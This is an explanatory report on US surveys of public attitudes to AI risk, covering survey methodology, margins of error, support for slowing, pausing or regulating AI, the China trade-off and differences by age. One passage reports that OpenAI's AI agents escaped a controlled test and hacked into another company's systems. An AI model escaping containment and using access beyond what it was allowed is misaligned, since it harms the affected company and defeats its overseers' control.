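# Public views of AI risk by age, education, politics and AI use, and their relation to trust in AI companies and governments

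## What the surveys measure and how to read a subgroup figure

Survey research on public views of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is young. Pollsters ask samples of the public whether AI will do harm, whether it is developing too fast, whether governments should restrict it, and whom they trust to handle it. Most of the published work covers the United States. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 63% of Americans think the technology is moving too fast. Answers differ by party, age, gender, education and how much people use AI. The measured size of those differences depends a good deal on which questions pollsters ask and which people they survey.

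Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early survey of American public opinion on AI in 2019. They conducted it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and tested whether it mattered if a question used the term "AI", "robots" or both. The wording made little difference to which applications people thought used the technology, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The review draws on a database of studies from 2014 to 2023, and over half of the surveys in it date from 2022 or 2023. The share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

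### Six attitudes behind one headline

"Americans fear AI" can refer to at least six different attitudes. Expected harm is a forecast that AI will be bad for the country, for jobs or for the respondent personally. Worry is a feeling, and only 4% of the questions in the review's database concern emotions. Support for a slowdown is the view that AI is developing too fast or should develop more slowly. Support for restrictions covers any limit on building or using AI, from regulation in general to a pause or a ban. Trust in AI companies is stated confidence that they will build AI responsibly. Confidence in government to regulate is the belief that a government can regulate AI effectively, and many people who lack that belief still want government regulation.

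One person can hold several of these attitudes at once. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times about a September poll, includes an interview with Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to write assignments and help with tests. She is also deeply concerned about its effects on children, objects to the president's opposition to regulation, and doubts that the Democrats would do any better. These views are consistent because her use of AI reflects what the tool does for her, her wish for regulation concerns what companies should be allowed to do, and her doubt is a prediction about politicians. A pollster who asked her only about Washington's competence would count her among the opponents of regulation. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in the same story, expects people to overuse AI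 and grow lazy, but its speed "doesn't really bother" her.

Many adults want more regulation of AI without expecting AI to do the country more harm than good. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on two University of Pennsylvania survey waves, found that 68% of adults in the summer thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 39% expected a negative impact on the country. Even if everyone in that 39% wanted more regulation, at least 28% of adults would want it without expecting a negative impact. In Pew's survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If that figure and Annenberg's 68% both hold for the same public, at least a third of adults think the government has regulated too little and also doubt that it can regulate well. This overlap is calculated from two surveys with different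 dates rather than measured directly, but the percentages would have to be much lower for there to be no overlap.

Other pairs of findings seem harder to reconcile. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents to a September poll wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for them personally, so at least 7% must have given both answers.

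Respondents who answer "too little" to Annenberg's regulation question are judging what the government has done so far. They have not endorsed any particular restriction, and might oppose a pause or a licence requirement if a pollster described one.

### Who answers

Polling organisations find respondents in two main ways. Some recruit a probability panel by randomly sampling the population, so that everyone has a known chance of being invited, and then draw each survey's respondents from that panel. Pew, Annenberg and AP-NORC (the Associated Press with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago) work this way. Others use an opt-in panel of people who signed up themselves, and weight their answers afterwards so that the sample resembles the population. YouGov (2026), which conducts the CBS polls, describes its panel as opt-in.

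Surveys that recruit at random can still have low response rates. For its July 2026 poll, AP-NORC (2026) reported that 24.9% of the households it had approached joined the panel and that 29.7% of the members it invited completed the survey, which gives an overall response rate of 7.4%. Random recruitment still has an advantage over an opt-in panel because the organisation approaches respondents rather than waiting for them to volunteer. Opt-in panels also have a problem with careless or fake respondents. Dreksler and colleagues cite Pew research in which 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers that leaned systematically positive, which matters a lot for a view that 5% hold but hardly at all for one that two-thirds hold.

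Sampling in the field as a whole is worse than in the best panels of either type. Of 112 studies for which the review had sampling information, 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments, 39% made some effort to match the population, and 18% used probability samples.

Weighting means counting some respondents more heavily than others. If people without a degree make up a smaller part of the sample than of the country, the pollster gives each of them a weight above 1. This corrects for characteristics that the pollster knows and includes, usually age, sex, race and education. It cannot correct for other traits that make people more likely to answer surveys. A fondness for technology may well be one of these traits, and that could bias an online survey about AI.

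Weighting also reduces precision, because an estimate varies more by chance when some respondents count much more than others. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), weights ran from 0.1 to 5.0, so one respondent could count fifty times as much as another. The design effect, D, is the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance of an estimate compared with a simple random sample of the same size. CBS approximates it as 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and a mean of 1, D is 1.64. Annenberg, which calculates D differently, reports 1.67 for its summer wave, so its 1,320 respondents give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 790 people.

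This report draws repeatedly on four surveys, one of which had two waves. The dates and sample size of the AP-NORC poll come from an article about it in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*. The margins of error marked "about" in the table are estimates, scaled from those the same organisations published for other surveys in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) reported ±1.8 points for 3,488 adults, and AP-NORC reported ±3.7 points for 1,165 adults in July and ±2.6 points for 2,596 adults in April.

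| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Adults | Panel | Margin of error, all adults (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | 5,119 | probability | about ±1.5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first wave | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | probability | ±3.5 |
| Annenberg, second wave | 16 June–19 July | 1,320, of whom 1,241 also took part in the first | probability | ±3.5 |
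| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | opt-in | ±2.5 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | probability | about ±2.8 |

The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that reflects chance in sampling. Pollsters usually set it at the 95% level, which means that if they repeated the whole survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. The margin doesn't cover other sources of error. CBS warns that its margin leaves out bias in who joins the panel or answers the survey. Narrative Strategies (2026), a consultancy that polls registered voters, concedes that a traditional margin does not strictly apply to its sample, which it did not draw at random. The ±2.5 in the CBS row is thus a weaker guarantee of accuracy than it appears next to the other margins.

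### The margin on a difference

A subgroup breakdown, which pollsters also call a crosstab, reports a result separately for groups such as age bands or parties. The margin on the front page of a poll does not apply to it. In the April poll, AP-NORC (2026) gave ±2.6 points for all adults but ±3.8 for Democrats, ±4.3 for Republicans and ±6.0 for independents. And anyone who wants to know whether two groups differ needs a wider margin still, because chance can push one group's figure up and the other's down at the same time. For two groups that contain different people, the margin on the difference between their percentages is

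1.96 × √( D × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that gave the answer, written as fractions (0.74 for 74%), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed in each group, before weighting. D is the design effect. The factor is 1.96 because 95% of chance variation falls within 1.96 standard errors of an estimate. Multiplying the result by 100 gives percentage points.

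In the Annenberg summer wave, 74% of the 213 respondents under 30 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of the 289 aged 65 and over. The two terms in the square brackets are 0.74 × 0.26/213 and 0.70 × 0.30/289, which add up to about 0.00163. Multiplying by 1.67 gives 0.00272. The square root of that is 0.052, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.102, a margin of about 10 points. Since the difference between the groups is 4 points, the data are compatible with young people being anywhere from about 14 points more likely than older people to hold this view to 6 points less likely, and don't establish which group is more likely to hold it.

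The partisan gap, the percentage-point difference between Democrats and Republicans on the same question, was 22 points in that wave. That is well above the margin of error, which is just under 7 points with 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. With D at 1.67 and opinion near an even split, two groups of 200 people each must generally differ by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, two groups of 500 by about 8, and two groups of 1,000 by about 6. A smaller difference does not show that the groups agree, because often the pollster has just interviewed too few people to detect a disagreement.

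The formula is an approximation because the design effect, D, varies by group. The margins AP-NORC printed in April imply a D of about 1.7 for Republicans and 1.9 for independents. The formula also doesn't correct for searching through many comparisons to find a large difference. Annenberg's summer report has eleven questions and ten groups, sorted by party, use and age, which makes well over a hundred possible comparisons between groups. Even if no groups differed, about six of those comparisons would exceed their margins by chance. A difference that appears in several surveys is far more credible than the most striking one in a single crosstab.

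The formula suits two separate samples, so measuring change over time takes a different calculation when the same people are interviewed twice. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves. Because a person's answers in spring and summer resemble each other, following individuals gives a more precise estimate of change than comparing separate samples. The share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 points between the waves, with a 95% range from −2.1 to +7.2. Among the people interviewed twice, the average change was 3.4 points, with a narrower range, from −0.3 to +7.1, that still includes zero.

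Surveys also differ in whom they count as members of a group. Independents made up about a third of the weighted sample in the May CBS poll, a fifth of respondents in AP-NORC's April poll and an eighth in Annenberg's summer wave. These gaps reflect how the surveys classify people who lean toward a party, not a change in party loyalties. AP-NORC and Pew count leaners as members of the party, Annenberg's party variable appears to do the same, and CBS seems to count them as independents. The independents in one survey are therefore a different mix of people from those in another, and the makeup of the Democratic and Republican groups also varies a little.

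Annenberg also groups respondents by how often they used AI in the past month: non-users never used it, light users used it once or twice or a few times, and heavy users used it many times or almost every day. People move between these groups. The spring wave had 195 non-users and the summer wave had 253, so a change in non-users' views may partly reflect a change in who belongs to the group.

The groups also overlap. In the summer, 37% of adults under 30 were heavy AI users, compared with 21% of those 65 and over, so a raw comparison of young and old is partly a comparison of heavier and lighter AI users. A regression can separate age from AI use by estimating the difference associated with one characteristic while holding the others in the model fixed.

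### Wording and sponsors

Small changes to a survey question can shift the results by more than the gap between two age groups. Pew in February and AP-NORC in September found nearly the same share saying AI was advancing "too fast", 63% and 64%. But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers (too fast, about right, too slow) left almost nobody undecided. Only 2% in the Pew survey said AI was advancing too slowly, compared with 8% in the AP-NORC poll. The seven months between the surveys may explain some of this fourfold difference, but I would not expect them to explain all of it.

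Some survey questions include a reason in each answer option. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) reports a poll in which registered voters chose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. The result gives some indication of how voters weigh those two considerations, but it doesn't measure support for a slowdown when no reasons are given, and the poll doesn't cover adults who aren't registered to vote.

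Many organisations that pay for AI polls have a stake in the result. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called in 2023 for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults from the firm Bryson Gillette. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, publishes polls of registered voters. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry trade body, also surveys the public about AI. Dreksler and colleagues warn that such interests can lead to cherry-picked results, and point to medicine, where industry funding is associated with pro-industry conclusions. Nobody has shown the same pattern in AI polls.

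A sponsor can influence the picture a poll gives through its choice of subject as well as through loaded questions. In the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 69% of voters agreed that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities". The agree-or-disagree format invites agreement, but when CBS asked adults in May whether AI would increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs, 65% chose "decrease", so the slanted format seems to have made little difference. A sponsor has more control over the subject. In *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, voters divided 42% to 39% over whether AI would be more helpful or more harmful. A reader who saw only that poll would get a different picture of the electorate from one who saw only the poll on jobs.

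A sponsor's published margin of error may leave out the effect of weighting. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports ±2.2 points, which is the margin for a simple random sample of 2,000 people, although the pollster weighted the answers. With a design effect like Annenberg's, the margin would be ±2.8 points.

### Missing trackers and untested measures

When Dreksler and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2025, they knew of no long-running survey of American attitudes to AI. Germany had one, with about a thousand respondents a month between 2020 and 2024. Without such a series, a difference between two polls may be due to a different question or panel as easily as to a change in opinion.

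That gap has narrowed. In 2026, Pew repeated its 2024 questions on confidence, and Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in two successive springs whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. Gallup (2026) has a yearly series with Bentley University. The National AI Opinion Monitor, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), has collected three national waves since October 2024, though not from a random sample. These series are still short, and their questions are worded differently.

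The review also criticized the shortage of validated measures, which are sets of questions that researchers have tested to see whether they capture the intended attitude and do so consistently. Single questions are noisy, and combining several into one score averages out some of the noise, but only 35% of the surveys in the database did that. Psychologists have built scales for general attitudes to AI, but the big polls mostly report one question at a time.

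Differences in question wording matter most for trust. Pew asks how confident people are that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly. CBS asked in May what AI companies are trying to achieve, and 78% thought they wanted to give themselves more power. A respondent could believe that and still expect the companies to behave responsibly, so neither result can substitute for the other, even though both could be reported as findings about trust in AI companies.

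## How many people want AI slowed, paused or restricted

Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is moving too fast, and a similar share say the government has done too little to regulate it. Support for a ban is much harder to measure because it depends on which alternative the pollster offers. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the same ban to mandatory safety measures.

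### Too fast

In 2026, four organisations asked Americans about the pace of AI. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) covers a January poll that asked registered voters about the use of AI in the United States rather than its development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives all the answers behind the 63% figure from February. YouGov asked adults in May for *The Economist*, and AP-NORC asked them in late September, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

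| Poll, 2026 | Respondents | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | registered voters | about 60 | about 30 | 6 | – |
| Pew Research Center, February | adults | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| YouGov, May | adults | 71 | 27 | 2 | – |
| AP-NORC, September | adults | 64 | 27 | 8 | – |

YouGov found that 71% of people said "too fast", 8 points more than Pew's 63%. But YouGov's three shares add up to 100%, while 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". One way to make the polls comparable is to exclude Pew's unsure respondents. Among the 84% who gave an opinion, 75% (63/84) said "too fast", 4 points more than in YouGov's poll.

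The recalculation assumes that the unsure people would have divided like everyone else if Pew had pressed them for an answer, but they might not have. Pew's "too fast" figure would have stayed at 63% if they had all said "about right", and reached 79% if they had all said "too fast". An even split between those two answers would give 71% too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow, which is exactly what YouGov found. That could be a coincidence, but the two polls may be consistent with the same public opinion.

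AP-NORC's result is harder to reconcile with the others. That poll too left almost nobody undecided, so its 64% is comparable to YouGov's 71% and Pew's recalculated 75%, but it is lower than both. It is also the latest of the four polls, so the table shows no sign of a growing majority.

Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% less fast. Some people surprised by the pace may welcome it, so the 51% should not be counted as people who want a slowdown.

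People can say AI is moving "too fast" without wanting anyone to act. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September came closer to asking about action. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% of the poll's 1,277 respondents said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the remaining third were unsure or gave no answer. Among those who took a side, about 81% favoured slowing down. Either figure is defensible, but a headline can make the majority look narrow or large depending on which one it uses.

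### Careful development and more regulation

Majorities are larger when pollsters ask people to choose between care and speed. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored careful development. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll in which 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, while 23% preferred rapid progress despite possible errors. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the United States than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

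These results are weaker evidence of support for a slowdown than the high percentages suggest. The Axios Harris question paired the fast option with errors, which few people would choose. Reuters/Ipsos asked the same people both of its questions, and 73% ranked safety first but only 55% called a slowdown a good thing. At least 18% of respondents therefore put safety first without endorsing a slowdown. Some of them may believe that companies can develop AI safely at the present speed.

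In the summer, 68% of respondents told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, a large majority for a question that offered a middle answer. Another 22% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said it had done too much. In a May Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

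Specific rules are about as popular as regulation in general. In AI Policy Institute polling, 65% said companies should have to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release, while 22% preferred that this be voluntary. When asked about a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful systems, 71% supported it and 13% opposed it. The Institute has an interest in finding support for regulation, but its question about the bill included the opponents' argument that testing would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

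### A pause, a ban or a complete stop

The most detailed poll on stopping advanced AI comes from an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The pollster first gave respondents short descriptions of expert-level AI and superhuman AI, and asked about benefits as well as risks.

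Sixty-four percent of respondents said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. For expert-level AI, 57% took one of these positions. Most of them (40% of all respondents) would allow development once it was proven safe and controllable, while 17% wanted it never developed. Only 5% wanted companies to build either kind as quickly as possible, although about half expected advanced AI to arrive quickly and with minimal safeguards.

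In the same survey, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% of respondents must therefore have supported both. A person could want a pause now and slow development afterwards, but many respondents may also have approved of anything that sounded cautious, with little regard for the exact measure.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey compared a temporary ban, guardrails and no regulation, two at a time. The ban would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until further research had shown such systems to be safe. The guardrails would require safety and security measures for the most advanced models.

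| Question to likely voters, June 2026 | For the first position (%) | For the second (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it: agree or disagree | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 |
| Temporary ban or guardrails | 21 | 66 | 13 |

At most 21% of these voters can have the ban as their first choice among the three policies. Since 63% preferred it to no regulation, at least 42% chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. The ban could therefore win or lose a vote by a wide margin, depending on the alternative offered.

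The 21% also depends on how the question was worded, so it shouldn't be treated as the true level of support. The Institute told respondents that guardrails would address extreme risks, for example by preventing AI "from evading human control". Anyone who believed this had little reason to want a ban. Voters who doubted that guardrails would work could choose the ban, but the question gave them no reason for doubt. The 82% has the opposite weakness, because it comes from an agree-or-disagree question that didn't mention who would enforce the rule or what it would cost.

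The same survey included parallel questions about data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. A ban on new data centers in the respondent's own community beat unregulated construction by 57% to 21%, but lost to construction with AI guardrails by 47% to 38%. The local ban kept two-thirds of its support when respondents were offered a middle option, whereas the ban on more powerful AI kept one-third. This may be because voters find it easier to judge what a data center would do to their town than what an unbuilt AI system would do to the world.

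Very few Americans want to stop AI altogether, according to a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll. More respondents saw a government role in restricting AI than in promoting it. CBS attributes the reluctance to stop partly to hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs and partly to a perceived need to compete. The finding is compatible with the 17% who told the Future of Life Institute that expert-level AI should never exist, because a ban on expert-level AI, unlike a complete stop, would let people keep the chatbots and medical tools they already have.

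### When falling behind China is the price

President Trump and other opponents of strict rules in Washington argue that regulation would hand China the lead in AI, but most voters still choose regulation when pollsters present that trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if those rules might cede the lead to China. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters surveyed by the same firm also favoured stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. The Fox News question on careful development also named China and produced the same result.

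To measure how much support a policy loses when China is mentioned, a pollster would have to describe the same policy to two random halves of a sample and mention China to only one. The AI Policy Institute survey allows a rougher comparison. When the Institute gave helping American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors as the reason to oppose safety review, voters preferred review by 69% to 19%. When the next question gave red tape and slower innovation as the reason, they preferred review by 68% to 20%. The argument about foreign competition seems to have been no more persuasive than the one about red tape.

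Support was lower for a proposal to work with other countries on shared safety standards, at 55% to 26%, compared with 71% to 13% for the domestic testing bill. The Institute told respondents that opponents of the proposal feared slower progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The 16-point difference in support can't be confidently attributed to concern about China, because respondents had also just read that an international agreement might give foreign governments influence over American companies, and some people dislike international agreements whatever the subject. A majority still supported the proposal after reading these objections.

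One possible reason the warning has limited force is that few Americans think their country is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal and 33% were not sure. Leadership also matters less to the public than the political argument implies. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, 34% said somewhat important and 22% said not too or not at all important. In September, AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

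The September CBS poll nevertheless found most people wanting the United States to develop AI faster than China, along with their wish for a slowdown. There is no logical conflict between these wishes, because one concerns the American pace compared with today and the other concerns it compared with China's. Suppose the United States now moves at pace u and China at pace c. A new American pace v satisfies both wishes if

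c < v < u

The United States could slow down and still stay ahead of China if it is currently moving faster. If it isn't, China would have to slow down as well. Many Americans want that to happen. Among voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, 64% supported restrictions on sharing AI hardware and software with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. Swartz reports majority support in March 2025 for slowing China's AI development. It is consistent to want both countries to slow down and the United States to stay ahead, but the American government can directly impose only the American slowdown.

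It is also possible that fewer people hold both views than the two majorities suggest. If 60% of adults wanted a slowdown and 60% wanted to outpace China, the overlap could be as small as 20% of adults. Separate questions also let respondents endorse both goals without choosing between them. The questions that forced a choice better show which goal people would give up, and in those most people gave up the lead. That doesn't mean they consider the lead unimportant. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 71% chose maintaining America's strategic advantage and keeping powerful AI from its enemies, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Together, these polls suggest that most voters rank safety above staying ahead, and staying ahead above the freedom of AI companies.

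These trade-offs are all hypothetical, though. Change Research asked about stricter rules that would *potentially* cede the lead, and accepting a possible loss in a survey is easier than accepting an actual one.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 moved opinion

Americans heard alarming news about AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger to humanity. By then, 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If such events change opinions quickly, answers to repeated survey questions should have shifted.

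Opinion had been fairly stable before then. Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The share answering "too little" in Annenberg's survey rose 2.5 points between spring and summer, which is well within what chance could produce. The rise cannot be a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure, because Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers.

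Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose by 11.8 points between the two Annenberg waves, from 49% to 61%, with a 95% range from 6.9 to 16.6 points. The survey could therefore detect a large change in opinion within four months, and it found none on regulation.

CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, after the disclosures. In it, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Any reaction to the disclosures should be easiest to see on this question, because agents that break out of a test are close to a textbook case of AI getting out of control. The share could have fallen during the intervening year and risen again after the incidents, but there is no evidence of such a fall.

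Reuters/Ipsos found a slight increase on another question. The share saying AI has a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. If both polls had a 3-point margin of error, the margin on the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points, so the increase could be chance. The September high is also weak evidence of a real increase, because some month has to be the highest. Since the August poll came after the first disclosures, the comparison mostly tests the effect of the September news.

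Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a larger change. The share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level of 40%. Because there is only one reading a year, the rise cannot be tied to particular events.

Support for slowing AI dates back to at least July 2023. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* describes a YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute from 18 to 21 July 2023, in which 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. This was eight months after the launch of ChatGPT and three years before the agent incidents. The Institute's polls allow a rough comparison over time. In 2023, 62% were somewhat or mostly concerned about AI and 21% were excited, compared with 56% and 18% in June 2026. The samples differ, so the 6-point fall in concern may not be real, but concern certainly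 did not surge.

All of these polls could have missed small effects. With samples of about 1,300 people, a rise of 2 or 3 points after the disclosures would be hard to distinguish from chance, and some groups may have changed their views while the total stayed the same. Even a clear rise would not have established the cause, because the incidents came in the same few months as the companies' own calls for a slowdown and an election campaign in which data centers were an issue. A better test would compare people interviewed just before and just after a disclosure in the same survey. Annenberg nearly had such a test by accident, since it interviewed half of its summer sample between 7 and 19 July. If those interviews had run a week or two longer, some respondents would have answered before they could know that OpenAI's agents were responsible and others afterwards.

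## Differences by age and gender

Concern about AI has risen among young Americans but not in the country as a whole. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a Pew Research Center analysis, McClain and Park (2026) report that the share of adults under 30 who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in August 2023 to 55% in June 2026. Among all Americans, the share was 52% in both months, largely because concern fell by almost as much among people aged 50 to 64.

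| More concerned than excited (%) | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

The series goes back to 2021, but Pew described AI differently in that year's question, according to a footnote in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). In 2023, the oldest adults were 19 percentage points more likely than the youngest to be mainly concerned about AI. By 2026 the difference was 4 points, and McClain and Park treat the two groups as equally concerned.

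Gallup found an even sharper shift among 18-to-29-year-olds. The share who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. They were 10 points below the national figure in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell over the past year, from 30% to 20%. It is therefore no longer safe to conclude from 2023 polls that worry about AI rises with age.

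### Expected harm

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives narrower age bands, with 39% at ages 30–49, 38% at 50–64 and 35% at 65 and over. The oldest group was also less certain, with 21% answering "not sure", compared with 8% of the youngest. Without the unsure respondents, the figures from youngest to oldest are 52%, 44%, 43% and 44%, so adults under 30 were more likely to expect a negative impact, with no clear difference among the older groups.

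Leaving out people with no opinion changes the age gap even more when the question is about personal impact. Among all respondents, 37% of the youngest and 28% of the oldest expect a negative impact on themselves. Among those with an opinion, the shares are 42% and 39%.

When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the United States over ten years, older adults were less likely than younger ones to expect a negative impact. In the summer wave, 47% of adults under 30 expected one, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The gap remains when unsure respondents are excluded, at 52% and 34%.

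### Is AI moving too fast?

Polls disagree about which age group is most worried about the pace of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found almost no difference, with 61% to 65% of each age group saying AI was advancing too quickly. In September's AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those 60 and over said "too fast". Those figures come from Pointer (2026), *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, an Epoch Times report that loosely describes people who gave this answer as wanting AI slowed. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times confirms that younger adults were more likely to give it, but includes no percentages by age. In early May, YouGov found older adults more worried, with 64% of adults under 30 and 79% of those 65 and over saying "too fast".

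Chance probably does not explain so large a conflict. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives AP-NORC's overall margin of error as ±2.9 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. If AP-NORC interviewed about 300 people under 30 and 700 aged 60 and over, the margin on the difference between them is about 9 points, slightly less than the 10 points it found. YouGov's 15-point difference would be well outside the margin for two groups of 300.

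How the two organisations find respondents may matter more. Young people appear relatively relaxed in several surveys on YouGov's opt-in panel. In a second poll in late May, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Among those under 45, 45% expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 32% negatively. A May poll by CBS News (2026) on the same panel found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. By contrast, surveys that recruit at random mostly find that young adults are at least as worried as older adults.

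Young people who sign up for online surveys may like technology more than other young people do. Careless answers, which tend to be positive on opt-in panels, could also make young respondents look more positive if such answers are more common among people who give a young age. But 60% of under-30s on YouGov's panel said they were worried about AI replacing jobs their families rely on, so they are not positive about everything. The random samples deserve more weight on this question, and they suggest that young adults are at least as likely as older ones to think AI is moving too fast.

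### Regulation and the 2025 Axios Harris poll

In the spring and summer Annenberg waves, the youngest and oldest adults were more likely than those in between to say the government had done too little to regulate AI. In summer, the share was 74% at ages 18–29, 64% at 30–49, 67% at 50–64 and 70% at 65 and over. In spring, the shares for the same groups were 70%, 57%, 65% and 73%.

Allowing for Annenberg's design effect, the 10-point difference between the two youngest groups in the summer just exceeds its 9-point margin of error. The 6-point difference between people aged 30–49 and the oldest group is within its margin, though the 16-point difference in spring exceeded it. The second wave adds less confirmation than a new sample would, because Annenberg mostly interviewed the same people twice. If the 40-year-olds it recruited happened to be unusually relaxed about AI, the dip would appear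 in both waves.

An independent sample shows no such dip. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 78% of Generation Z adults (born 1997–2008), 75% of Millennials (1981–1996), 76% of Generation X (1965–1980) and 74% of Baby Boomers (1946–1964) thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The share was 55% in the Silent Generation (1928–1945), 36% of whom gave no opinion. The U shape is still possible, but another survey would need to confirm it.

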